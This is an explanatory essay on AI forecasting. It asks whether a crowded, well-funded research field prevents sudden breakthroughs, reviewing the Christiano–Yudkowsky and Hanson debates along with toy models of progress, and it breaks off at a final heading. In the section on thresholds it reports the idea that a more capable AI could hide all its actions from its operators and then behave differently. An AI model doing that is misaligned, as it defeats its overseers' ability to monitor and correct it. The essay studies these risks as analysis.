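# Does heavy investment in AI research prevent sudden breakthroughs?

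## The question and the people who argue about it

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a large, competitive and well-funded research field can still produce sudden breakthroughs. When a laboratory finds a better way to build AI systems, its new system might be far ahead of everything before it and surprise everyone outside the laboratory. Or the idea might first appear in a weak form, while several other groups are already working on something similar, so that the new system is about as good as a forecaster would have expected next year's best system to be. The continuity argument is that a field like AI normally produces the second outcome, because so many well-funded people are looking for valuable ideas that they find them early and gradually. Its best-known defender is Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do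 what people intend). Its best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, who thinks a deep insight can lie where few people are looking, however much the field as a whole spends.

The disagreement matters most when an old paradigm is reaching its limits. A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI systems. One is pretraining large language models, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Another is training those models by reinforcement learning, in which they practice reasoning through problems and are rewarded for right answers. While a paradigm is working well, forecasting is fairly easy, because performance improves at a more or less steady rate as developers add computing power and data. But if each further dollar spent on pretraining yields less improvement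 than the last, progress comes to depend on ideas that nobody has yet made to work, and forecasters can't use the old trend to predict how much those ideas will improve performance.

In an exchange quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern says that "progress is made out of stacked sigmoids", which are S-shaped curves that start slowly, steepen and then flatten. Alexander illustrates the idea with the technology industry's profits. He had not seen the graph, but he imagines that they grew at a fairly constant rate because smartphones and online retail were taking off just as personal computers matured. If AI paradigms overlap like that, total progress can stay smooth even though each paradigm flattens. If the next paradigm arrives late or starts out steep, progress stalls and then jumps. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom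 & Doom 1*, expects a jump because he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence and that a quite different, more brain-like kind of AI will get there abruptly.

The answer also affects how people should prepare. With gradual progress, Alexander writes, it will become obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to react, although nobody will be in control. With a sudden jump, safety researchers must have their methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first system holds most of the power. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a more technical reason to prefer continuity. Developers will probably use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which is less likely to work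 if the two differ greatly. Raemon, a commenter Alexander quotes, still finds the gradual world potentially more frightening, because partial upheavals could wreck any plan that assumes stable conditions.

### Frontier, discontinuity, takeoff

The frontier is the best performance that any group has reached at a given time. Many sudden gains happen below it. For example, a team may learn of a better training method and suddenly turn its useless system into a respectable one, without surpassing the world's best. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this case in their 2021 debate. Christiano said he expected such leaps "all the time for individual AI projects" but not at the state of the art, where people have already made the easy improvements.

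A discontinuity is an advance much larger than the earlier trend predicts. People often measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has been rising by 3 points a year and a new system raises it by 30 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better benchmark score, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A historian with the right measure could draw a smooth curve through both years, but nobody living through the later one would call it smooth. OpenAI's GPT series of language models is a milder example. The commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, a standard score for how well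 a model predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from that score which new abilities GPT-3 would have.

Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest impact to AI that transforms the world. It can be defined by what AI systems can do or by what they have changed, and Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats the two separately. Alexander's later *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the kind of fast takeoff closest to a sudden breakthrough, in which a single key insight carries AI from brute pattern matching to real intelligence with nothing in between. But evidence about takeoff is only partly evidence about breakthroughs, because either can happen without the other. AI systems could speed up AI research until thousands of small improvements arrive within months, producing a fast takeoff with no key insight. A new paradigm could also jump years ahead of trend on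 some important task while the economy carries on much as before.

### What "smooth" can mean

The word "smooth" can refer to three different properties. Step size is how far a single idea moves the frontier when it first appears. Lead time is how long the first group to use the idea stays ahead of the next group. Advance visibility is how much warning outsiders have that an idea is about to work. Christiano expects small steps, short leads and plenty of warning, but these often don't go together.

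Chipmaking shows that a company can keep a long lead even when its technology improves in small steps that the whole industry can see. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, improves its transistors this way, yet rivals with billions of dollars to spend have found it very hard to catch up. Yudkowsky raised this in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, saying that TSMC had an advantage it did not share and that Intel had held one before it. He also asked how Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, could keep charging what Christiano estimated as a tenfold markup. Christiano answered that Nvidia had historically sold few of these chips, especially outside gaming, so competitors had little to gain from catching up. He expected the lead to shrink as the market grew. Even on his account, then, a company that improves in small steps can keep a long lead while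 its market is small.

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said it did far better than specialists expected, even though the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. He granted that its components probably had precedents elsewhere in AI research, but he thought only DeepMind had the ability to combine them. On this account, AlphaFold 2 was a large step with little warning, and it gave DeepMind a lead, at least for a while. Christiano did not deny the step. He said he had no idea how many people had been working on the problem, guessed that the result was worth fairly little, and said he would be surprised by research whose value greatly exceeded its cost. Even a tenfold return would not surprise him if someone had picked the example because it worked.

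Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how big a step Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant of 2021, was. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence." He was comparing it with earlier assistants that people could use, and he explicitly left out prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano was thinking about the underlying models, which improve steadily as developers scale them up. He expected the visible steps to reflect "arbitrary decisions about when to release something." Public surprise is rather weak evidence that any single idea was large, because a laboratory can make many small improvements in private and release them all at once.

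### From the 2008 debate to Christiano's test

The argument is older than language models. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about the question in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated it live in 2011, and MIRI later collected the material in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

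Hanson began on November 12, 2008, with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few key ones.

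Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead, an early form of the lead-time question. More competitors and leaks of information shrink the gap between first and second place, while "lumpy" designs, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added some factors of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. So even in 2008 they shared much of the framework but disagreed about which factors would dominate in AI.

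Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and the "gradualist torch," as Alexander calls it, passed to Christiano. On February 24, 2018, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. By the same reasoning, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

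World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. If output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 30 percent in four successive years, it slightly more than doubles, and if it then doubles again in the fifth year alone, takeoff was slow. If it instead grows by 3 percent in each of those four years and then doubles in the fifth, takeoff was fast. Even a slow takeoff therefore involves growth at nearly seven times the present rate. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, because weaker AI transforms a good deal before the most powerful AI exists. Yudkowsky thought this was a false reconciliation, saying that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

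Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same one-to-four ratio to estimates of past world output. The years after 1300 nearly qualified, because output doubled in 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200. But output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period, so the case technically did not count.

The test has a weakness as evidence about breakthroughs because it measures the whole economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. The part of the economy that runs on AI starts out so small that its growth barely shows in the total until AI is nearly powerful enough to change everything. Yudkowsky objected instead that regulation would keep AI from raising output much. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but companies would still spend years getting permission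 to sell it. He expected ordinary growth until AI destroys the world, and was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before then. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally that people rely too heavily on economic output. These objections are fair, because a "fast" result could come from a brilliant secret insight, slow regulators, or AI's small starting share, and no one could tell which from the output figures alone.

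### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* on September 14, 2021, by typing section-by-section comments into a chatroom. Christiano joined him late that evening, and they argued for about two hours. MIRI published the transcript on November 22. It is part of *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series Rob Bensinger edited and posted.

The participants came from most of the organizations then working on the subject. Besides the two principals, Yudkowsky and Christiano (then at the Alignment Research Center), *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI. According to MIRI's index, Ngo and Yudkowsky opened the main series on September 5 by discussing how hard alignment is. Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky for two further conversations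 about AI progress between September 20 and 24, and Shulman discussed trend extrapolation with Yudkowsky the same week. Christiano and Yudkowsky's last conversation ran from October 19 to November 27, with comments from Shah, Ngo, Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky.

MIRI left the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw," and they show people typing fast, misunderstanding each other, and qualifying what they said a minute earlier. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the September exchange looking for events before the end of the world that they would predict differently, and they found surprisingly little. Christiano kept offering bets, and Yudkowsky kept answering that his firm expectations were about what happens very late. They eventually agreed on one bet, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

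Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was certain. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave similar odds on Christiano's output test, putting a slow takeoff at 69 percent. Yudkowsky could imagine powerful AI arriving in the middle of the "gold rush," when dozens of companies are already chasing the same thing, though that sounded to him less like the history of technology he knew. Christiano's odds leave room for a real shock, and Yudkowsky also expects most years to look ordinary, so a single event will not settle their dispute over probabilities.

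## How a crowded field could make progress smooth

Christiano and Shulman base their case for smooth progress on four claims. People take a field's easy gains first. Someone tries a crude version of a valuable idea before the idea matters much. Progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single contribution rarely changes the total much. And a new method starts small, then grows into an industry as it becomes important. Christiano published part of this argument in 2018, and he and Shulman added the rest while debating Yudkowsky in September 2021. The claims rest on different assumptions, so one can be false even if the others are true.

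### Easy gains go first

If a hundred engineers have spent ten years making a translation program faster, they have already made the obvious improvements, and a newcomer will struggle to find another big one. For this reason, Christiano expected few sudden leaps at the frontier. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he also predicted that people would pour money into every technology relevant to powerful AI, until skilled researchers were scarcer than funds. The argument also depends on this prediction, because if a relevant technology attracts little money, a small group can still find easy gains in it.

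On this view, big wins still happen, but they go mostly to groups that are large relative to everyone who tried before. Christiano's usual example was the board game Go. Individual programmers wrote the best Go programs until DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on the problem. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky went over the numbers, Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He didn't think this was strong evidence against his view, because so few people had been working on Go.

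In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a small group might get lucky or be much smarter than its rivals, but that this becomes less likely as a field grows. He expected that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, had taken much more labor than competing entries. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had used perhaps 20 deep learning researchers, against a previous limit of one to three, and possibly a thousand times the computing power. But he would have been very surprised if the smaller team could have come close with the same computing power. If both are right, DeepMind's team was both larger and more skilled, so we can't tell from AlphaFold which advantage produced the jump.

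Yudkowsky also posed a hypothetical case in which 100 startups have $10 billion between them, and one of them, with $100 million, finds an idea that makes AI ten times as efficient. He asked whether that counts as a small amount of work, because the startup is small, or a large amount, because the whole search was expensive. Christiano counted it as small, and therefore as the kind of win he expects to become rare.

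I think the claim about easy gains is weakest here, because crowding alone doesn't rule the case out. A hundred groups will use up the easy gains quickly, but one of them can still be the first to look in the right place. Christiano must also assume that few ideas this good remain by the time a field has grown this large. He seems to have accepted that, since he said his view was partly "a claim about the nature of progress" and not only about efficient markets.

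He also named cases that counted against his view. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, both came from groups that were small relative to the rest of the field. Christiano thought the transformer was a much smaller advance than AlexNet and expected later advances to keep getting smaller. He said that within a few years, a clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing power would be very surprising. But he read the translation results in the original transformer paper as a gain of about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. This was more than he had expected, and he took it as evidence against his view.

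### A crude version comes early

In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a financial reason to expect weak AI systems before powerful ones. If a group can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth it for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn six months of "absurd profits." The same reasoning applies to the cheaper system, and so on back to something barely useful. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected coding assistants to follow this path, with crappy ones first and slightly less crappy ones after that. He said a discontinuity depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal, and he thought they would build it somewhat before.

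A crowded field can make progress smooth only if half-finished ideas are worth something. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how often they are. Yudkowsky said that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, and he compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. In a nearly identical reactor where they lead to 1,001, the reaction grows by about the same factor. A crude version of the second reactor exists earlier, but it produces almost nothing, so nobody can sell its output.

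Investors also have to notice the crude version in time. Yudkowsky doubted they would, because even financial markets react late. He had been reading about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, for several weeks before share prices fell sharply in September 2021. If traders who can sell within seconds are that slow, he argued, people can hardly count on investors to fund early AI at the right moment. This is a fair objection to any precise timetable, but a delay of a few weeks or months causes a large jump only if the technology improves a great deal in the meantime.

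The time between successive versions of AI matters more than their order. In one exchange, Christiano and colleagues discussed how long various AIs would need to "foom", or improve themselves explosively. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but he wasn't convinced that the gap between them would be more than two years. If it isn't, the faster AI arrives before the slower one has finished. Christiano's natural guess was that the time needed halves every year. At that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, although AI that speeds up research would shorten this.

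Even where the claim holds, it covers only some measures of progress. The Wright brothers' airplane flew after earlier machines had failed to. In a discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Cotra explained to Yudkowsky that Christiano would not expect "height flown" to rise smoothly, because almost nobody was trying to improve it. He would expect smooth progress in something like the cost per mile of travel, which many people were working to reduce and which the first airplane barely affected for years. Bensinger replied that how bad a first prototype is depends very heavily on the physics of the technology. If so, the slow start of aviation is rather weak evidence about AI.

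Crude versions also give outsiders no advance visibility if laboratories keep them private.

### Many contributions average out

Shulman argued from the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent draws tends to settle near its expected value. In a comment he added to the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, he wrote that the ideas explored so far, including those in past computer science, are "not so concentrated and lumpy" that this law fails as a first approximation, given thousands or millions of contributors. An algorithm that produced an unprecedented jump without weaker predecessors would therefore be a "separate, additional miracle," arriving just as AI began to speed up its own development. Shulman did expect progress to accelerate wildly at that point, but because AI would feed back into better hardware and software.

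A simple model shows how the averaging works. Suppose a field gains 100 points in an average year from *n* independent ideas. The size of each gain follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common, gains many times the average are very rare, and the standard deviation equals the mean. Adding up *n* ideas multiplies the expected total by *n* but the standard deviation by only √*n*, so the year-to-year variation, relative to the expected total, is 1/√*n*.

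With 4 ideas a year, each worth 25 points on average, the relative variation is 1/√4, or 50 percent, so a year of 50 or 150 points would be ordinary. With 400 ideas, each worth a quarter of a point on average, the variation is 1/√400, or 5 percent, and about two years in three bring between 95 and 105 points. Both fields average 100 points a year, but progress in the second is much easier to forecast.

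This result depends on the exponential distribution, which makes ideas fairly equal. Suppose instead that the gains follow a power law, so that the chance of an idea being worth more than *x* falls in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α. With an exponent α of 3, an idea twice as good is 8 times as rare. With an exponent of 1.2, it is only about 2.3 times as rare. For a large number of ideas, the ratio of the expected largest gain to the expected total is approximately

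Γ(1 − 1/α) × (α − 1)/α × *n*^(1/α − 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The table gives this ratio for fields of different sizes, using exact values for the small ones.

| How gains are distributed | 4 ideas a year | 400 ideas | 40,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 37% | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| Power law, exponent 1.2 | 75% | 34% | 16% |

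With an exponent of 3, progress in a crowded field is about as smooth as in the exponential case. With an exponent of 1.2, the best of 400 ideas brings about a third of a typical year's expected progress, and the field has to produce 64 times as many ideas to halve that share. The 1/√*n* rule doesn't apply here, because the standard deviation is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less. So how unequal ideas are can matter more than how many people are looking for them.

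The model also gives the odds of the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about. With 400 ideas a year and an exponent of 1.2, a single idea brings more than an average year's progress about once in 29 years. With an exponent of 3, that happens about once in half a million years. At an exponent of 1.2, a single idea worth ten years of progress comes along about once in 450 years, compared with about once in 180 years in a field with only 4 ideas a year. When ideas are very unequal, then, ten-year jumps are still rare on any one measure, but crowding does little to prevent them.

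The ideas also have to be independent. If every pair of gains has a correlation of 0.1, the relative variation for 400 ideas with exponentially distributed gains is about 32 percent instead of 5 percent, and adding more ideas barely reduces it. Gains could be linked if, for example, they all depend on the same supply of chips, or if one discovery makes dozens of smaller ones work.

The history of deep learning shows how hard it is to say what counts as a single idea. Yudkowsky's example of a big insight was learning to train deep networks without the signals inside them growing too large or fading away. Christiano thought this looked like an accumulation of small insights, since it involved several techniques, mostly developed in different places. Yudkowsky answered that an early discovery had shown that the problem could be solved, and that the other techniques kept the solution working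 in deeper and deeper networks. Christiano and colleagues didn't settle the matter, and Yudkowsky granted that this history doesn't strongly favor either side. If one idea made the others possible, though, they weren't independent of one another.

Apart from any averaging effect, crowding and smoothness might go together because fields that progress smoothly attract more researchers. When a field offers many small, profitable improvements, ordinary researchers can make progress, so companies hire a lot of them. Fewer people can contribute to a field that depends on a few very hard discoveries, and fewer try. If so, adding people to a field that advances in jumps would speed it up without making it much smoother.

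In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said that huge kinks in the graphs of AI performance at programming, or on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, would count against the averaging argument. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with far more impact than the transformer, rather than from greater spending. He read the existing data on software as "not drastically jumpy," meaning that fields didn't make ten years of gains in one year. He thought progress was even more continuous on the measures that bigger markets use.

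### From innovation to industry

Yudkowsky asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a large industry as a whole. Christiano agreed that this captured much of their disagreement. He thought innovations rarely have big effects when they first appear, because they "start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up." He said the Wright brothers' airplane had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it.

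Suppose the best AI method scores 100 on some measure and improves by 20 percent a year. A new method scores only 10 but doubles every year. After four years, the old method scores about 207 and the new one 160. After five, they score about 249 and 320. The best score therefore rises from 207 to 320 in the fifth year, which is about 2.4 years of progress at the old rate. That isn't a giant leap, and anyone following the new method had four years to anticipate it.

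But the old trend no longer predicts progress after that, because each further doubling equals 3.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. A new paradigm can therefore enter smoothly and still make progress several times faster. Christiano accepted that a new competitor that improved faster could produce giant wins, but he was betting that people would start using such a method when it was slightly worse than its predecessor, before it became a big leap forward.

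He thought that in 2021 deep learning was well on its way to becoming an industry. In his view, new ideas increasingly helped about as much as modestly larger models did, and the path ahead was clear to more and more people. He said it was less clear than in chipmaking only because the field was still smaller.

The weak point is the assumption that new methods need years to grow. A laboratory that finds a promising method in small experiments may already own enormous data centers built for the old method. Yudkowsky similarly said that an exciting result might get 100 times more computing power and become important in much less than five years. In the example above, moving the new method to larger machines could take it from 10 to well past 100 within months.

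Christiano answered in the follow-up conversation with colleagues that he expected future experiments to already be about as large as anyone could afford, so a new method couldn't suddenly be made ten times bigger. That seems right for ideas that are expensive to test, but it doesn't cover ideas that already work on a small computer. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether such ideas remain.

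### Other possible causes of smoothness

Progress could also be smooth even if individual ideas are big, and one possible reason is limited computing power. If performance depends mainly on how much computing power developers can buy, it will rise about as steadily as chip factories and data centers expand, even when research is erratic.

AI systems also have many replaceable parts. An airplane improves gradually partly because separate teams work on its engines, wings and electronics, and a breakthrough in one part leaves the others unchanged. Language models have fewer parts than an airplane, and their basic design is fairly uniform, but developers can separately improve the training data, the chips, the software that spreads the work across thousands of chips, and the many settings that control training.

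Knowledge may also spread slowly. If a field advances about as fast as its researchers learn, a brilliant paper won't change much until enough of them have learned to use it. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure a field's knowledge directly.

Finally, a crowded field usually moves faster, which makes every jump smaller when measured in years. An idea worth ten years of progress in one field is worth only one year in a field that moves ten times as fast, though the idea is equally powerful in both.

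These alternatives matter because people often cite smooth graphs to support the continuity argument. If limited computing power explains most of the smoothness, the graphs are weak evidence that competing researchers have already found the big ideas. A method that needed far less computing power could then break the trend, no matter how many people had worked on the old one.

### Leads and lulls

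All four of Christiano and Shulman's claims are relevant to step size. Whether advances are visible beforehand depends mostly on people trying crude versions in the open and on new methods growing into industries, since investors and competitors usually notice a company that is hiring and raising money. The case for short lead times is weaker. Several groups are likely to be close to the frontier once the easy gains are gone, but averaging doesn't affect lead time, which is consistent with TSMC's long lead in a steadily improving industry.

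Christiano's exception for large groups adds to this problem. He told Yudkowsky that he wouldn't be surprised if a group as large as all earlier efforts combined totally dominated. Rapid growth makes this situation common. A company that doubles its research budget every year spends about as much this year as in all earlier years combined, and one that triples its budget spends about twice as much. If one company grows this way while its rivals don't, it could make a large jump and keep its lead.

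Christiano thought sudden growth in the whole field would also matter. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. The continuity argument therefore applies to fields where effort is already high, and less well while effort is growing very quickly.

The argument also doesn't rule out lulls. Once researchers have taken the easy gains, the remaining ones are harder, so progress slows unless effort keeps growing. Averaging makes total progress predictable for a given supply of ideas, but it doesn't stop that supply from shrinking. Christiano pointed out to Yudkowsky that using 100 times more computing power is easy when it costs $1 million and a bit hard when it costs $100 million. At $10 billion, he said, companies would do it only for the most important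 tasks. If much of the recent progress came from such increases, progress would slow when companies could no longer afford them, even if researchers stayed as inventive.

A lull also makes the next jump look bigger. If the best score on a test has been rising by 3 points a year and slows to 1, an idea that adds 10 points is worth ten years of progress instead of about three. Christiano said that if "stack more layers", or making the same kind of network bigger, stopped working and a clever idea then made "crazy stuff happen," he would generally take it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

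## How a deep insight could escape a crowded field

Yudkowsky accepts that a crowd of researchers will use up the gains they can see, but he doubts that they will be looking at the one that matters. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano about a future in which AI already earns trillions of dollars, he said the decisive system might still come from a "weird outskirt" of the technology, where someone could invest a billion dollars before anybody else had invested a hundred million.

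Christiano agreed that his view predicts otherwise. He expects the decisive system to be a fairly plain example of technology that already makes a great deal of money.

### Secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses "secret" to mean a valuable fact that people could discover but few know. A crowd of researchers makes progress smooth only if its members can tell which approaches will work. Many companies build larger language models because everyone knows they are worth building, so none gets far ahead. But if only one group believes in an idea, the others will spend their money elsewhere, however much they have.

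Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed this question a week after the debate, when Bensinger suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common secrets are, in Thiel's sense of the word. Christiano hadn't read Thiel, but he thinks it generally takes a lot of work to turn an idea into something valuable, and that bigger rewards generally attract more people. Either would make a sudden jump less likely, because a secret that needs years of further work has little effect when it is first discovered, and one with an obvious reward soon has many people looking for it. Yudkowsky summarized Christiano's view as allowing for secrets, but only in tiny industries where the invention is worth almost nothing at first, as with the Wright brothers.

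Yudkowsky agreed that useful inventions often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano's argument needed several further premises. The decisive system would have to cost something like $100 billion, several parties would have to invest $10 billion first, and that investment would already have to buy much of the benefit. If a decisive idea costs only $100 million to develop, nobody has to spend $10 billion first.

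Bensinger added that even a perfectly efficient market doesn't reflect everything there is to know. Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the atomic bomb had been a problem that one person could solve in secret, Bensinger argued, somebody would have done so, and no amount of competition among arms makers would have prevented the surprise.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave his best reply to the outskirt scenario. He thought it unlikely that a technique could help with general problem solving but not with the other things people do with machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff." Companies trying to improve translation or programming would therefore find it too. He also argued that if a world-ending system can come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. He guessed that Yudkowsky would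 blame bureaucracy for their absence.

Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back most products, but he named programming assistants as a relatively unregulated industry where a big jump in income was more plausible. That makes Christiano's second point fairly easy to test. His first point is harder to judge, because a technique that is useful for everything once it works well can be useless until then.

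### A model of investment density

Investment density is how much effort goes into one line of research, rather than the whole field. Suppose a field has 1,000 groups, and one line of research leads to a very valuable idea. Each group on that line has a 1 percent chance of finding it each year, and groups working on anything else have no chance.

Suppose a field has 1,000 research groups, and each group working on the right approach has about a 1% chance of success per year. If 200 groups are working on it, they can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 successes a year, so the first takes about six months on average, and a second group makes the discovery independently about six months later. If only 2 groups are working on it, they can expect 0.02 successes a year, so the first takes about 50 years on average, and the other group then needs another 100 years on average.

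Instead of making the discovery independently, rivals can usually hire the first group's researchers, read its papers or study its product. The table shows what happens if they can copy any working idea within a year.

| | 200 groups on the right line | 2 groups on the right line |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first discovery | 6 months | 50 years |
| Average lead without copying | 6 months | 100 years |
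| Average lead if copying takes a year | 5 months | 1 year |

Copying reduces the lead from 100 years to one, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first success, because before then there is nothing to copy. It also doesn't make the first step smaller. Whether a one-year lead is dangerous depends on how much the technology improves in that year.

A field can concentrate its groups on the most valuable line only if people know which line that is. If 500 lines look equally promising, it is sensible to spread 1,000 groups evenly, which puts two on each, as in the example. If all 500 lines lead somewhere, the field makes about ten discoveries in the first year and looks very productive. But after each discovery, the other group on that line has only about a 1 percent chance of making it independently within a year. With 200 groups on a line, the chance that at least one of the others would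 do so is 86 percent.

Christiano would object that partial success is possible and that a weak early result would draw people in. To include this in the model, suppose the two groups working alone first have to find a crude version, which takes 50 years, and 198 other groups then join them to look for the full version. If each group again has a 1 percent chance per year, the full version takes about six months, and a second group finds it about six months after that. Early results therefore greatly shorten the first group's lead. But they also shorten the warning between the crude version and the full one to about six months, from the 50 years the original two groups would have needed.

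This happens only if people recognize the crude version as promising. Yudkowsky said that a slightly worse AI often exists, but it isn't the one whose exciting results persuade a board to spend $100 million scaling it up.

A long wait for a discovery doesn't prove that few groups were looking for it. If 200 groups each have a 0.01 percent chance per year of finding an idea, the first discovery takes about 50 years on average. In that case the field was looking in the right place, but the idea was hard to find.

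### Chimpanzees and thresholds

Christiano's argument from crude versions assumes that having most of an invention gives you at least some of its effect. Yudkowsky thinks this is often false. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the impact on their environment. He also asked where to find a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

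Some of his thresholds are in the environment, not the technology. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't. An AI that is only slightly more capable may be able to hide everything, and it then acts completely differently because it no longer has that reason.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay. He argued that natural selection didn't favor chimpanzees that could do science or build machines, so we shouldn't be surprised that they are bad at both. Evolution changes a species gradually on the one measure it selects for, reproductive success, while other abilities can change very quickly as a side effect. Similarly, features of human technology that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. But AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects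 usefulness to improve much more steadily. If a small change to a chimpanzee-like AI made it ten times as useful, someone would make that change early, while the AI was still weak in other ways.

He applied the same reasoning to universality, the ability to learn more or less anything given enough time. If universality is extremely helpful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first universal AI should therefore perform rather poorly.

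Yudkowsky thought this last point was very plausible. He also granted that progress toward general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and named GPT-3 as an early example of a broad but shallow system. But he thought Christiano had explained away the evidence too quickly. Natural selection favored ancestors who chipped handaxes and outwitted each other, he argued, yet the resulting brains were good enough for nuclear engineering. Since evolution adds genes slowly, a fairly small change in design must have opened up a huge range of abilities at once. He concluded that such changes are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

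He also pointed out that the first universal AI needn't be weak in every respect. Human ancestors couldn't write computer code when they began to think deeply, but an AI might already do it very well.

Both of them seem partly right. The human case is good evidence that a small change in design can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence that thousands of engineers, testing their systems for usefulness every week, would miss all the intermediate versions, because evolution did not search that way. Christiano's reply works if some intermediate versions are worth something to a customer. But if the other components only work once the last one is added, developers can try hard to make their systems useful and still see almost no usefulness until the end.

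### Fifty researchers or five thousand

Yudkowsky also doubted that progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, he said it sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people to do something, but that "core researchers often don't scale well past 50." If so, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers may be no better at finding a particular deep idea than one with 50. The larger laboratory can run more experiments and build better products, but the hard conceptual work still has to be done by a few people who talk to each other constantly.

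He offered no data for the number 50, and nobody in the exchange challenged it directly. But even if teams can't grow beyond that limit, a field can grow by adding more of them. With 5,000 core researchers, there could be 100 teams of 50. That is still plenty of competition if the teams research different areas and many of them research the right one. There would be much less competition if a handful of companies employed all 100 teams and assigned them to improve the same kind of model.

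The limit on team size also weakens one of Christiano's exceptions, that a group as large as all earlier efforts combined could leap ahead. If extra researchers stop helping after the first 50, a rich company can't make such a leap just by hiring, although it could still do so by buying far more computing power. If Yudkowsky is right, surprises are therefore more likely from small groups and somewhat less likely from giant ones.

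### Where a field ends

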